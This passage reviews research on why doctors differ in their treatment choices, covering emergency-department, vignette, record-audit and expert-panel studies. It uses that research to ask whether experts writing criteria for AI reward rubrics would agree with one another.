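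Doctors vary here in which patients they choose, so this doesn't show that a tired doctor treats the same patient differently. Leaving complicated patients to others near the end of a shift may even be sensible, since those patients would soon need a new doctor anyway. Still, a doctor's behavior can depend on the hour, so two doctors who start their shifts at different times could appear to have different styles.

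Patient selection also makes it hard to rank doctors by cost. When Chang and Obermeyer corrected each doctor's average charges for the patients that doctor tended to pick, 48 of the 62 doctors, or 77 percent, moved to a different fifth of the ranking. A random reshuffle would move about 80 percent. Patient selection probably doesn't account for nearly the entire ranking, so the correction may have added its own errors.

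Between midnight and 7 a.m., when only one doctor was on duty and had to see everyone, different doctors' patients did not differ significantly, as one would expect if doctors choosing their patients caused the daytime differences. But only 14 percent of visits were overnight, and that smaller sample could by itself explain the weaker result for patients' age.

### When patients can't choose their doctor

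The best way to rule out patient selection is to assign patients at random. Emergency departments sometimes come close, because someone with a sprained ankle gets whichever doctor is free. *Variation in Physician Practice Styles within and across Emergency Departments* (Van Parys, 2016) compared doctors in the same department, using 8.5 million visits for minor injuries in Florida and adjusting for the time of the visit. Sprains and cuts are fairly simple to treat, and doctors have less reason to pick and choose among patients who have them.

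Even so, doctors at the 75th percentile of spending spent 20 percent more than doctors at the 25th. Once the model accounted for the hospital, adding the doctor explained only 3 more percentage points of the variation in cost. High-spending doctors who stayed in emergency work also tended to move to high-spending departments. Molitor found no such tendency among cardiologists who changed regions, so doctors may find a hospital that suits their style more easily than a region that does.

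Emergency doctors also disagree about a more serious decision, whether to admit a patient. Coussens and Ly (2024), in *Variation in Emergency Department Physician Admitting Practices and Subsequent Mortality*, compared doctors within the same departments. Physician's Weekly reports that the data covered 2,098 clinicians and 105 departments. Clinicians at the 90th percentile for admission rate admitted 56.6 percent of patients with chest pain, while those at the 10th percentile admitted 32.6 percent. A clinician's admission rate was unrelated to how ill the patients had been before the visit, which suggests that clinicians who admitted more weren't seeing sicker people.

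Patients of the high-admitting clinicians were also more likely to leave the hospital within 24 hours, so some of the extra admissions were probably for minor problems. Ly told UCLA Health that the differences did not lead to better outcomes for patients. Two doctors in the same department could therefore easily disagree about the man with swollen ankles.

Doctors' rates may differ because of their skill as well as their views about when to act. *Missed diagnoses*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes how David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu examined this with 4.67 million chest X-rays from emergency rooms for US veterans. The hospitals assigned X-rays to radiologists at random. The researchers counted pneumonia as missed if the radiologist found none but the patient came back within ten days and had it.

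Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If they were equally accurate and differed only in caution, they would have missed fewer. The researchers estimated that skill accounted for 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 percent of the variation in missed cases. Gentzkow interprets this to mean that less skilled radiologists diagnose many patients because they aren't sure. A high diagnosis rate can therefore come from difficulty reading the image rather than a preference for caution, and a guideline about when to diagnose pneumonia won't fix that difficulty.

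### Variation where a standard exists

Guidelines recommend that patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, get antibiotics within three hours. In *Physician Variation in Early Sepsis Management*, Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2026) studied 9,180 such patients and 88 emergency doctors at four Utah hospitals between 2013 and 2017. Chance largely determined which doctor a patient got. About 39 percent of patients waited longer than three hours for antibiotics.

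For a typical patient, the average wait was 184 minutes, but it ranged from about 146 minutes with the fastest doctors to 222 with the slowest. Yet the doctor accounted for only 5.1 percent of the variation in waiting times. These results are compatible because one patient's wait depends on many other things, such as how sick the patient looks and how crowded the department is. Over many patients, these influences mostly average out. The median doctor in the study treated 105 patients with sepsis, and the reliability of an average over that many is:

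(105 × 0.051) ÷ (1 + 104 × 0.051) ≈ 0.85

So we can learn almost nothing about a doctor from a single wait, but a lot from the average of a hundred. The same reasoning applies to other studies in which doctors account for a small share of the variation. In *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation*, doctors accounted for 5.1 percent of the variation in how long patients stayed at six hospitals. But the average stay under a doctor at the 90th percentile was 50 to 108 hours longer than under one at the 10th, depending on the hospital.

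Peltan and colleagues found no sign that the faster doctors in Utah gave more antibiotics to people who turned out not to have an infection, so the slower doctors don't seem to have been trading speed for accuracy. The researchers then interviewed nine of the fastest doctors and nine of the slowest. Most doctors in both groups thought the sepsis protocols were useful, though the slower ones had slightly more doubts about treating everyone the same way. The groups differed more in how they worked. The fast doctors told nurses early what to watch for and got several tasks going at once. The slow ones tended to go step by step, and described waiting on the pharmacy or the laboratory as something they could do little about. The evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from eighteen interviews held at least five years after the measurements, but these doctors seem to have shared a standard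 and met it to different degrees.

Publishing a standard doesn't necessarily make practice more uniform. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* tracked adherence to 26 recommendations from a 2020 guideline. Adherence typically changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the differences between hospitals did not shrink.

Colleagues therefore differ partly because they depart from a standard they share and partly because they disagree about what it should be. Billing data can't separate these two causes. A surgeon who performs many spinal fusions may reject the guideline, or may accept it and believe that most of the patients they see are exceptions. The surgeon may be right about some of them. *Pediatric Emergency Care Variation* argues that studies of large datasets miss the reasoning behind individual decisions and so risk treating good judgment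 as a fault.

The distinction matters for rubrics because a doctor writing one sets down a standard, which doesn't reflect practical problems such as pharmacy delays. The fastest and slowest doctors in Utah would probably both give points for antibiotics within three hours. Likewise, cardiologists who differ fivefold in their use of stress tests may write fairly similar criteria about them, because they can look up a guideline. Much of the decision to admit a patient with worsening heart failure isn't covered by a guideline, so there is less reason to expect doctors' criteria to agree more than their practice does.

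## Surveys in which doctors judge the same written case

Differences between patients complicate every comparison based on billing records. Researchers can rule out these differences by giving every doctor the same written description of a patient, called a vignette, and asking what they would do. Of all the ways to study ordinary medical practice, this one comes closest to having experts write criteria for an AI, where a developer shows an expert a health question and asks what a good answer should contain.

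### A thousand schoolchildren in New York

The best-known early study, the American Child Health Association's *Physical defects* (1934), used real children. According to Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, which summarizes a later article by the pediatrician Harry Bakwin, the association found that 61 percent of 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York City had already had their tonsils out. A group of doctors examined the rest and recommended the operation for nearly half. A second group then examined only the children the first group had passed, and a third examined those the second had passed. Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen* gives the counts for the last two rounds, and the count for the first can be estimated.

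| Examination | Children examined | Tonsillectomy recommended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about 390 | about 175 | 45% |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% |

Only 65 of the thousand children still had their tonsils and no recommendation to remove them. Wennberg discusses the study in *Tracking Medicine*. In a passage quoted by Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011), he explains that the association repeated the examinations to make sure it missed no child who needed surgery, and he guesses that with more rounds, doctors would have recommended surgery for nearly every child. If they had recommended it for 45 percent of the remaining children each time, seven more rounds would have left about one child without a recommendation.

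The fact that the rate stayed steady is more informative than how high it was. Suppose the doctors had all ranked the children's tonsils in the same order and differed only in strictness, so that half of them would operate on the worst 60 percent of the original group and the other half on the worst 30 percent. They would still recommend surgery for 45 percent of the children in the first round. But the children who passed would mostly be the healthy ones, so the rate would drop to about 14 percent in the second round and 8 percent in the third. Differences in strictness (level noise) therefore can't explain the steady rate on their own.

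The doctors may have disagreed about which children had bad tonsils, which would be pattern or occasion noise. Or each group may have expected about half of any set of children to need surgery and picked the worst half of the children it saw. The association could have told these explanations apart by mixing some of the children already chosen for surgery back in with the others. Tonsils also swell and shrink, so a few children may have looked different the second time.

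*Do physicians have a bias toward action* (1991) tried to repeat the study with written cases about children. One set of reviewers rated how likely they would be to insert ear tubes, order an X-ray or send the child to an emergency room. Other doctors then read the cases on which the first reviewers had been least likely to act. These doctors were more inclined to act, clearly for ear tubes (p = 0.004) and less clearly for X-rays (p = 0.076). Noise alone, or a standard that shifts with the cases at hand, should also have made new reviewers less inclined to act on the cases that the first reviewers thought most needed it, but they were not less inclined. This suggests a bias toward action, though the evidence is strong only for ear tubes.

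### The survey of cardiologists and its samples

*Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (Cutler, Skinner and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the most informative vignette survey, which asked American doctors about heart patients and asked older Americans what care they would want.

| Group | People selected | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologists | 999 | 614 | 61.5% |
| Primary care doctors | 1,333 | 967 | 72.5% |
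| People on Medicare | 4,000 | 2,882 | 72.1% |

After excluding incomplete answers, the researchers had responses from 598 cardiologists. These response rates are good for busy people. *Knowledge and attitudes of primary care physicians in the management of patients*, another vignette survey, went to 12,000 doctors by fax and email with the offer of a $20 gift card, and 8.5 percent responded. When so few people answer, those who do may have unusual views. The survey that Cutler and colleagues used came with $20 in the envelope and was followed up by telephone.

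### Two men with severe heart failure

Patient A was a routine case, with controlled chest pain in the version for cardiologists and controlled blood pressure in the version for primary care doctors. Both groups said how often they would see the patient. The guideline for the patient with chest pain was a visit every 4 to 12 months, but 21 percent of cardiologists wanted visits more often than every 4 months.

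The other two patients are much sicker. Patient B is 75 and has class IV heart failure, the most severe kind, with symptoms even at rest. He takes all the medicines that might help, a recent stent didn't help, and bypass surgery isn't possible. A monitor shows short bursts of abnormal heart rhythm that he doesn't notice. Patient C is 85, also has class IV heart failure, and comes to the office more breathless than usual. When the doctor turns up his oxygen, his blood oxygen rises from 85 to 94 percent and he feels more comfortable.

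The survey listed possible actions, and doctors rated how often they would take each one for such a patient, from "always/almost always" to "never." The table shows the share of cardiologists, *p*, who would take each action at least most of the time. The chance that one of two randomly chosen cardiologists would do so and the other would not is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| Action | Cardiologists who usually would | Chance that two differ |
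|---|---|---|
| Patient B: implantable defibrillator | 62% | 47% |
| Patient B: pacemaker | 45% | 50% |
| Patient B: discuss palliative care | 29% | 41% |
| Patient C: discuss palliative care | 44% | 49% |
| Patient C: intensive care | 18% | 30% |
| Patient C: pacemaker | 14% | 24% |
| Patient C: catheter in the lung artery | 2% | 4% |

The most surprising result is that 62 percent of cardiologists would usually have recommended a defibrillator, even though the American cardiology societies' 2005 guideline recommended against it for class IV patients. The device shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, but its wires can fail or become infected, and it can make death painful. Cutler and colleagues add that Medicare refused to pay for it in such patients.

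Up to half of patients like these die within a year, so the researchers argue that every doctor should at least discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort, with them. Only 29 percent of cardiologists would usually discuss it with Patient B. A patient's values might justify choosing or refusing such care, but not a doctor's failure to bring it up.

These results are a reason to doubt that a published guideline will make experts' criteria agree, though the cardiologists may have answered without looking up the guideline.

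The percentages may also exaggerate some disagreements. "Most of the time" and "some of the time" fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but two doctors who chose them might treat nearly the same patients. The cases also omit relevant details. Whether this type of pacemaker suits someone with severe heart failure depends partly on the timing of the heart's electrical signals, which the description of Patient B doesn't mention. Some cardiologists who recommended it may have imagined a patient whom it would help. An expert who writes criteria for a short health question has to make many more assumptions of this kind.

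### Cowboys and comforters

Cutler and colleagues classified cardiologists as "cowboys" if they would, at least most of the time, recommend one or more intensive treatments for each of Patient B and Patient C. For Patient B, these treatments were a repeat X-ray of the heart's arteries, a defibrillator or a pacemaker. For Patient C, they were intensive care, the lung artery catheter or a pacemaker. "Comforters" would usually discuss palliative care with both men. Primary care doctors answered only about Patient C, so the researchers classified them on that case alone.

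By these definitions, 26 percent of cardiologists were cowboys and 27 percent were comforters. Among primary care doctors, the figures were 23 and 44 percent.

The researchers describe cowboys as unlikely to be comforters, which is true of the primary care doctors but not of the cardiologists. Of the 415 cardiologists in the main analysis, 75 were cowboys only, 80 were comforters only, 33 were both and 227 were neither. Cowboys were slightly more likely than other cardiologists to be comforters, 31 percent against 26, a difference that chance could easily produce. So a cardiologist's criteria for Patient B could reward the defibrillator, the conversation about dying, both or neither, and a developer who knew whether they rewarded one could infer little about the other.

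Cowboys were more common among older doctors and those who practiced alone or with one partner, but all the measured characteristics together, including how doctors were paid and whether they worried about lawsuits, explained only about 6 percent of the variation in who was a cowboy and 4 percent in who was a comforter. Cutler and colleagues attribute most of the remaining variation to beliefs about which treatments work. They infer this by elimination, as researchers do with "unwarranted" variation, so "beliefs" also includes anything the survey did not measure.

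Doctors' answers also differed by age in an earlier survey, Christakis and Asch's *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support*. Among the 485 Pennsylvania internists who responded to its hypothetical cases, younger doctors were more willing to withdraw life support.

### How well one answer predicts the next

A doctor who treats one patient intensively may not do the same with the next. Of the 170 cardiologists who would usually give Patient C an intensive treatment, 90 percent would also give one to Patient B. Some of that overlap is to be expected, because the two men have much the same disease and at least 62 percent of all the cardiologists would have treated Patient B intensively, since that many chose the defibrillator alone.

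Answers are much less consistent across a range of cases. Dine and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Correlations of Physicians' Practice Intensity and Certainty During Residency Training*, gave 23 vignettes about tests, referrals and treatments to 325 doctors in training around Philadelphia. Each doctor's average answer was a fairly reliable measure of intensity, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But an average over 23 cases hides a lot of inconsistency. If the cases were roughly comparable, a score of 0.68 implies that the answers to any two of them had a correlation of only about 0.08:

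23 × 0.08 ÷ (1 + 22 × 0.08) ≈ 0.67

So level noise made up only about 8 percent of the disagreement about a typical case, and pattern noise and occasion noise together made up the rest. Correcting for a doctor's overall intensity would leave most of the disagreement in place.

Dine and colleagues also found almost no relationship between how intensive doctors' answers were and how certain the doctors were of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a confident expert's answers are moderate. The hospital program where doctors were training explained about 13 percent of the variation in intensity, and personality explained about 3 percent.

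Surveys like this one can make doctors look more divided than they are, because researchers choose cases that doctors disagree about. Dine and colleagues started with 34 vignettes and dropped 11 because faculty in a trial run had agreed on them too much. Disagreement about the remaining 23 is weak evidence of how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

*Appropriate use criteria for echocardiography in the Netherlands* covered a broader set of questions. Nine cardiologists rated an ultrasound of the heart as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate in 154 written scenarios. All nine gave the same rating in 64 scenarios, or 42 percent. In another 65 they differed, but their average matched the rating in the original criteria they were reviewing. Their average departed from those criteria in 24. Averaging the nine opinions thus removed much of the disagreement, and a developer who hired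 only one of the nine would not have had that benefit.

Experts can also rule out a treatment that should be the patient's choice. *Cardiology providers' recommendations for treatments and use of patient decision aids* reports a survey about patients with several blocked heart arteries, for whom stents and bypass surgery can both be reasonable. Respondents marked both as appropriate only half the time. Surgeons were less likely than cardiologists to favor stents. Most respondents said they would use a decision aid with every patient described, but over half of that group had ruled out one of the two treatments in at least one case. Such an expert might write one criterion that rewards explaining the options and another that penalizes one of those options.

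### From doctors' answers to regional spending

Cutler and colleagues then tested whether doctors' answers predict what Medicare spends. They used 74 hospital referral regions with at least three cardiologists, one primary care doctor and three patients in the surveys. The outcome was spending in the last two years of life on people with fatal illnesses, adjusted for local prices, age, sex and race. In simplified form, their model was:

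log of spending = constant + *a* × cowboy share + *b* × comforter share + *c* × share wanting visits too often + *d* × share wanting them too seldom

"Too often" and "too seldom" mean more or less often than the guidelines recommend for Patient A. The researchers also ran the model with patients' answers, both alone and together with the doctors' answers.

| Answers used | Regional variation explained |
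|---|---|
| Cowboys and comforters | 36% |
| Cowboys, comforters and frequency of visits | 62% |
| Patients' preferences | 20% |
| All of these | 66% |

Once the model includes doctors' answers, adding patients' preferences contributes only 4 percentage points. When preferences are entered first, doctors' answers contribute 46. A region where the share of cowboys was 15 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher spent about 12 percent more.

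Much of this predictive power came from the question about routine visits. When Cutler and colleagues looked only at primary care doctors, the shares of cowboys and comforters explained 5 percent of the variation, and adding the frequency of blood pressure visits raised this to 55 percent. Only 25 of the 570 primary care doctors wanted visits more often than the guideline advised, so the result depends heavily on a few people, though it held up in repeated resampling of the survey data. Office visits themselves cost little, but the researchers suggest that frequent visits lead to more tests, which lead to more procedures.

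Doctors' answers could also predict spending without causing it. Sheiner, who attributed most regional variation to illness, suggested that doctors in less healthy regions may recommend closer follow-up because their own patients need it. But doctors in the poorest quarter of regions were, if anything, less likely to want a visit within three months. Living in an unhealthy state also doesn't make a defibrillator a better choice for Patient B.

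### The 35 percent and 12 percent estimates

Cutler and colleagues estimate that end-of-life spending in the regions they surveyed would fall by 35 percent if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter, and all doctors followed the guidelines on visits. This is among the paper's most quoted numbers, and calculating it from the published coefficients and average shares gives nearly the same result.

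| Change | Doctors affected | Effect on log of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cowboys fall from 24% to none | 24% | −0.16 |
| Comforters rise from 37% to all | 63% | −0.13 |
| Nobody wants visits too often | 12% | −0.13 |
| Nobody wants visits too seldom | 5.7% | +0.02 |
| Total | | −0.40 |

A change of −0.40 in the logarithm means multiplying spending by about 0.67, a fall of 33 percent.

The same approach gives the estimate of 12 percent for spending in the year after a heart attack. The researchers also give "up to 12 percent" for all Medicare spending, but that figure is harder to follow. Their coefficients for overall spending are mostly larger than those for the end of life, and the table's arithmetic would turn them into a fall of about 38 percent, so it is safer to treat this overall figure as a rough guess.

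Cutler and colleagues call the calculation conjectural, and it does rest on strong assumptions. It assumes that changing doctors' views would change spending by as much as the comparison between regions suggests. It also extrapolates from 37 percent of doctors being comforters to all of them. But it starts from particular recommendations that guidelines advised against, whereas older estimates of waste started from the spending of a cheap region.

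### Survival after a heart attack

Cowboys might be right to do more if they were unusually skilled. To check this, the researchers linked the survey to 560,392 Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 2007 and 2010 in 137 regions. On average, 68 percent survived a year and Medicare spent $45,827 on each.

Going from a region with no cowboys to one with only cowboys would add about $7,600 in spending per patient and change one-year survival by +0.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.0 to +2.2. None of the four measures of doctors' views predicted survival, separately or together. Patients in regions with many cowboys were also no more likely to get a stent on the day they arrived, which is when stents help most. Of 17 measures of hospital quality, two were significantly related to the share of cowboys, and both were worse where cowboys were more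 common. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 17 measures.

The interval doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but real regions differ by much less than all or nothing. The bigger limitation is that the vignettes described patients with heart failure, while the outcomes were for patients with heart attacks. The study doesn't directly show whether Patient B would live longer with a defibrillator, or how he would feel.

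### Whether doctors do what they say

Vignettes are useful for studying practice only if doctors' answers reflect what they do at work. In their 2019 paper, Cutler and colleagues cite several studies in which answers predicted behavior. In 1997, for instance, David Wennberg (a coauthor of the 2019 paper, not the founder of the Dartmouth Atlas) and other researchers found that doctors' stated readiness to order tests predicted local rates of coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Sirovich and colleagues in 2008 and Lucas and colleagues in 2010 analyzed the same doctor surveys as the 2019 paper and found that doctors' answers favored more intensive care where Medicare spent more, but neither study accounted for patients' preferences.

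A review, *Clinical vignette-based surveys*, concludes that vignettes measure the quality of doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment decisions better than medical records do. For bedside skills such as talking with patients, actors posing as patients work better. This is good evidence that vignettes show whether doctors know what to do, but weaker evidence that they measure intensity of care, where there may be no right answer to score against. Dine and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had compared their intensity score with actual practice.

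The main gap in the 2019 study is that the researchers had no permission to link doctors' answers to their individual billing records. They showed that about 13 doctors' answers predict spending in a whole region, but they could not show whether a cardiologist who recommends a defibrillator on paper implants many in practice.

The answers suggest that doctors weren't trying to pass an exam, since they would then have avoided a treatment that the main guideline advised against. Cutler and colleagues assume that the answers reflect everything that shapes a doctor's decisions, including money and local custom. If so, the answers are more useful for predicting practice, but the same influences might also affect the criteria that a doctor writes for an AI reward.

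### How well the survey measured patients' preferences

Patients' preferences may have seemed unimportant because the survey measured them badly. It asked whether people with mild chest pain would want tests or a specialist that their doctor thought unnecessary, and 73 percent wanted the tests. It also asked whether, with less than a year to live, they would want a respirator to gain a week or a month, and whether they would take drugs for comfort that might shorten their lives. Only 8 percent counted as wanting aggressive care at the end of life, or one or two of the roughly 20 patients in each region.

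A rough calculation shows the problem. If every region had the same 8 percent, samples of 20 would still give regional averages with a standard deviation of about 6 points. The actual figure was 7. By the reliability formula used earlier for surgeons, only about a quarter of the variation in this measure was real:

(7² − 6²) ÷ 7² ≈ 0.27

For the four patient measures, the same calculation gives between 20 and 40 percent. The doctors' measures are somewhat better, at about 40 to 45 percent, even though fewer doctors than patients answered in each region. This kind of noise makes a measure's effect look smaller, so the study probably understates the influence of both groups, and understates patients' influence more.

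Cutler and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They reply that patients' preferences had no strong relationship with spending even in regions with at least 20 patient responses, but 20 is about the average, so this is a weak test. A better reply is that earlier work linked people's answers to their own Medicare records and found that those who said they wanted more care did seek more, so the questions measured something real about individuals. The evidence supports the view that doctors' opinions matter more than patients' for spending near death, but the difference is probably smaller than 62 percent versus 20 percent.

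### Comparison with the studies of people who move

Finkelstein and colleagues attributed about half of the regional gap in care to patients, compared with the 20 percent here, but the two figures measure different things. The first is how much the gap would shrink if patients were the same everywhere, and the second is how accurately a set of answers predicts spending. About half of the patient share in the first figure could also be due to health, whereas the survey study looked only at preferences, among people who were all close to death. When Cutler and colleagues turned to total Medicare spending, the preference for comfort became a significant predictor.

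The results for cardiologists are harder to reconcile. Badinski and colleagues found that cardiologists' own style explained only 3 percent of regional variation in cardiology, while cardiologists' vignette answers explained 36 percent of the variation in end-of-life spending. The studies measured different outcomes and, more importantly, defined the doctor's contribution differently. A study of doctors who move counts only the habits they take with them, whereas a survey counts whatever they say, including what they picked up from colleagues where they work.

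Suppose a cardiologist in Miami would send Patient C to intensive care because everyone there does, and would stop recommending it after a year in Minneapolis. The survey would record the Miami recommendation as the doctor's belief, while the mover study would attribute it to place. Molitor found that cardiologists who move go about two-thirds of the way to local practice within a year, which makes this plausible. Confirming it would require giving doctors the same vignettes before and after a move.

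Even so, where doctors practice accounts for little of the disagreement between them. Cowboys clustered in certain regions more than chance would produce, but after correcting for small samples, differences between regions made up only about 5 percent of the variation in who was a cowboy, and the rest was among doctors in the same region.

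## Record audits and trials that try to separate error from legitimate difference

When one cardiologist would give Patient B a defibrillator and a colleague in the same city would not, one of them may be making a mistake, or both may be practicing reasonably. To find out which, some researchers audit patients' records to see whether doctors had good reasons for their decisions. Others give doctors or patients new information and measure how much of the variation goes away.

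### How reviewers judge a record

Experienced doctors who audit care by reading records and judging whether the treatment was right seldom agree with one another. Casparie (1996), in *The ambiguous relationship between practice variation and appropriateness of care*, cites a review of 12 such studies, only two of which found fair to good agreement. Knowing the outcome also sways reviewers. In one experiment, 112 anesthesiologists rated the same care lower when the case ended in permanent rather than temporary injury.

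In the 1980s, researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method that sets the standard before anyone reviews a patient's record. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how researchers review the evidence on a procedure and list detailed patient types, called indications. One indication for heart surgery or a stent specifies how bad the chest pain is despite the best drug treatment, which arteries have narrowed, how well the heart pumps, the stress test result and the surgical risk. Most lists contain between 200 and 3,000 indications.

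A panel of experts, often nine doctors from several specialties, then rates the procedure for each indication. A rating of 1 means the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and 9 means the reverse. The panelists rate everything at home, meet to discuss their differences, and rate everything again. Nobody pushes them to agree. The median rating decides the category:

- 7 to 9: appropriate
- 4 to 6: uncertain
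- 1 to 3: inappropriate
- any median, if the panel disagrees: uncertain

Suppose nine panelists give an operation ratings of 1, 2, 2, 3, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, but the panel is split between low and high ratings, so the operation counts as uncertain. Each doctor, working alone, would have called it clearly right or clearly wrong.

A procedure is "appropriate" here if its benefits exceed its harms by enough to make it worth doing, ignoring cost. It is "necessary," a stricter label, only if failing to offer it would be improper care. If an operation is appropriate but not necessary, a surgeon who performs it and a surgeon who doesn't can both be practicing acceptably.

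Finally, trained nurses summarize the records of real patients, and researchers match each patient to an indication. The result depends heavily on what the original doctor wrote down, and Fitch and colleagues warn that records are sometimes too vague to judge.

### Whether high-use areas do more inappropriate procedures

If treatment rates vary only because doctors in high-use areas operate on more people who don't need it, the variation reflects error. Chassin, Kosecoff and colleagues tested this in *Does Inappropriate Use Explain Geographic Variations in the Use of Health Care* (1987). They chose areas with high, average and low use of three procedures, and randomly sampled Medicare patients who had one of the procedures in 1981. The procedures were coronary angiography, surgery to clear the neck arteries (carotid endarterectomy), and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach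 through a flexible tube.

Across all the areas, 17 percent of angiograms, 32 percent of neck-artery operations and 17 percent of endoscopies were inappropriate. These shares were only slightly higher in high-use areas than in low-use ones. The rates below come from Casparie's review, and the percentages come from *The relationship between geographic variations and overuse of healthcare services*, by Keyhani, Falk and colleagues.

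| | Angiography | Neck-artery surgery | Upper endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures per 10,000 people, low-use area | 22 | 6 | 100 |
| Procedures per 10,000 people, high-use area | 50 | 23 | 149 |
| Inappropriate, low-use areas | 15–17% | 29% | 15% |
| Inappropriate, high-use areas | 18% | 30% | 18–19% |

Chassin and colleagues concluded that differences in appropriateness can't explain the differences in rates, and the angiography figures support this. The low-use area had about 3.3 inappropriate angiograms per 10,000 people (15 percent of 22), and the high-use area had 9 (18 percent of 50). Without these, the rates would have been 18.7 and 41, and the ratio between the two areas would have fallen only from 2.3 to 2.2.

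Casparie points out that the absolute numbers are less reassuring. People in the high-use area were nearly three times as likely to have an inappropriate angiogram, and about a fifth of the area's 28 extra procedures per 10,000 people were inappropriate.

Doctors in the high-use area also seem to have had a lower threshold for using angiography. According to *How Coronary Angiography is Used* (1987), their patients were older, had milder chest pain and had received less intensive drug treatment. Most of these patients still fell within the range the panel accepted.

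In 1990 Lucian Leape and other members of the team published a finer comparison, across 23 neighboring counties in California, where illness should differ less. Casparie reports that inappropriate use accounted for 28 percent of the variation in angiography rates between counties but was unrelated to the rates of the other two procedures. Keyhani and colleagues summarize the same study as finding no relationship at all. Either way, the test was weak because some counties had no cases of some procedures, and one critic argued that there were too few data to detect a relationship even if one existed.

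Later evidence is limited but consistent with this. Keyhani and colleagues screened more than 114,000 titles and found only five studies of the question. In one, inappropriate angiography after a heart attack was less common in high-cost areas (12.2 percent) than in low-cost ones (16.2 percent). In another, inappropriate chemotherapy for early cancer was twice as common in high-cost areas, but still only 6.3 percent of cases.

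Comparisons of individual doctors show a similar pattern. Casparie describes a British study in which some family doctors referred patients to a hospital 2.5 times as often as others. Removing every referral that might have been inappropriate would have lowered that ratio only to 2.1.

### Where the extra procedures come from

Most of the variation seems to come from patients for whom a procedure is acceptable but optional. Guadagnoli, Landrum and Normand (2001) classified 44,294 Medicare patients with heart attacks in 95 hospital referral regions by how appropriate angiography was for them. Regions differed least in how they treated patients who were unsuitable for it. Differences in the overall rate came mainly from patients for whom angiography was uncertain, or appropriate but not necessary. Correcting all the underuse or all the overuse would still have left large differences between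 the regions' rates.

A few busy surgeons can make a large difference to how often an optional operation is done. Leape, Park and colleagues (1989), in *Relation Between Surgeons' Practice Volumes and Geographic Variation in the Rate*, looked at who performed the neck-artery operations in Chassin's areas. Surgeons who did at least 15 a year made up 15 percent of the surgeons performing the operation in the high-use area and 4 percent in the low-use area. They accounted for 60 percent of the high-use area's additional operations. About a quarter of all the surgeons did only one.

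Wennberg attributed variation to uncertainty, but this pattern fits a rival explanation. *Variation literature review and discussion* (2014), from New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission, describes Chassin's 1993 argument that individual doctors are enthusiastic about different treatments rather than uncertain. The two views are compatible, because confident doctors can disagree when their profession lacks good evidence. Brook, Park and Chassin found that 28 percent of neck-artery operations by high-volume surgeons were appropriate, compared with 40 percent of those by low-volume surgeons. Yet a developer looking for an expert on these operations would most likely hire the surgeon who does 30 of them a year.

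Audits that review only completed procedures can't detect patients who needed one and didn't get it. Casparie's team avoided this problem by asking Dutch orthopedic surgeons to record every patient aged 15 to 45 with a long-lasting knee problem, whether or not they performed arthroscopy. Under guidelines approved by the surgeons' national society, 17 percent of the 305 patients who had the procedure should not have had it, and 19 percent of the 311 who didn't have it should have.

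That amounts to about 52 unnecessary arthroscopies and 60 missing ones. If every decision had followed the guidelines, the total number of arthroscopies would have risen only from 305 to 313, even though 18 percent of the decisions were wrong. A surgeon's overall rate can therefore be almost exactly right when many of the individual decisions are wrong.

### When a second panel rates the same cases

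These percentages all depend on what a small group of experts considered appropriate. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested how much the percentages would change with a different group. Three panels rated the same scenarios for hysterectomy, and another three rated scenarios for coronary revascularization (bypass surgery or reopening an artery from inside). Each panel had nine members, chosen at random from lists of nominated experts.

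Any two heart panels agreed on about 95 percent of scenarios when deciding whether the procedure was inappropriate. This sounds excellent, but panels that rarely use a label will agree most of the time by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each panel called about 5.5 percent of scenarios inappropriate, two panels would agree on roughly 90 percent by chance. Observed agreement of 95 percent would then give a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The published kappas were 0.52 for the heart procedures and 0.51 for hysterectomy. The heart panels agreed much better on which procedures were necessary, with a kappa of 0.83. Experts apparently recognize the patients who must have a procedure more consistently than the patients who shouldn't.

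When Shekelle and colleagues applied the criteria to real patients, one panel's criteria could classify twice as many procedures as inappropriate as another's, using the same records. They concluded that such criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

Panels from different countries can disagree even more. Casparie reports a study in which an American and a Canadian panel each set criteria for the same patients. The table shows the share of procedures each panel's criteria classified as appropriate.

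| Procedure and patients | American panel | Canadian panel |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography, American patients | 76% | 51% |
| Angiography, Canadian patients | 77% | 58% |
| Bypass surgery, American patients | 91% | 85% |
| Bypass surgery, Canadian patients | 88% | 85% |

For American angiograms, changing the panel moved the result by 25 percentage points. Changing from American to Canadian patients moved it by only 1 point under the American criteria and 7 under the Canadian. Who wrote the criteria mattered more than where the doctors practiced. For bypass surgery, the choice of panel made little difference.

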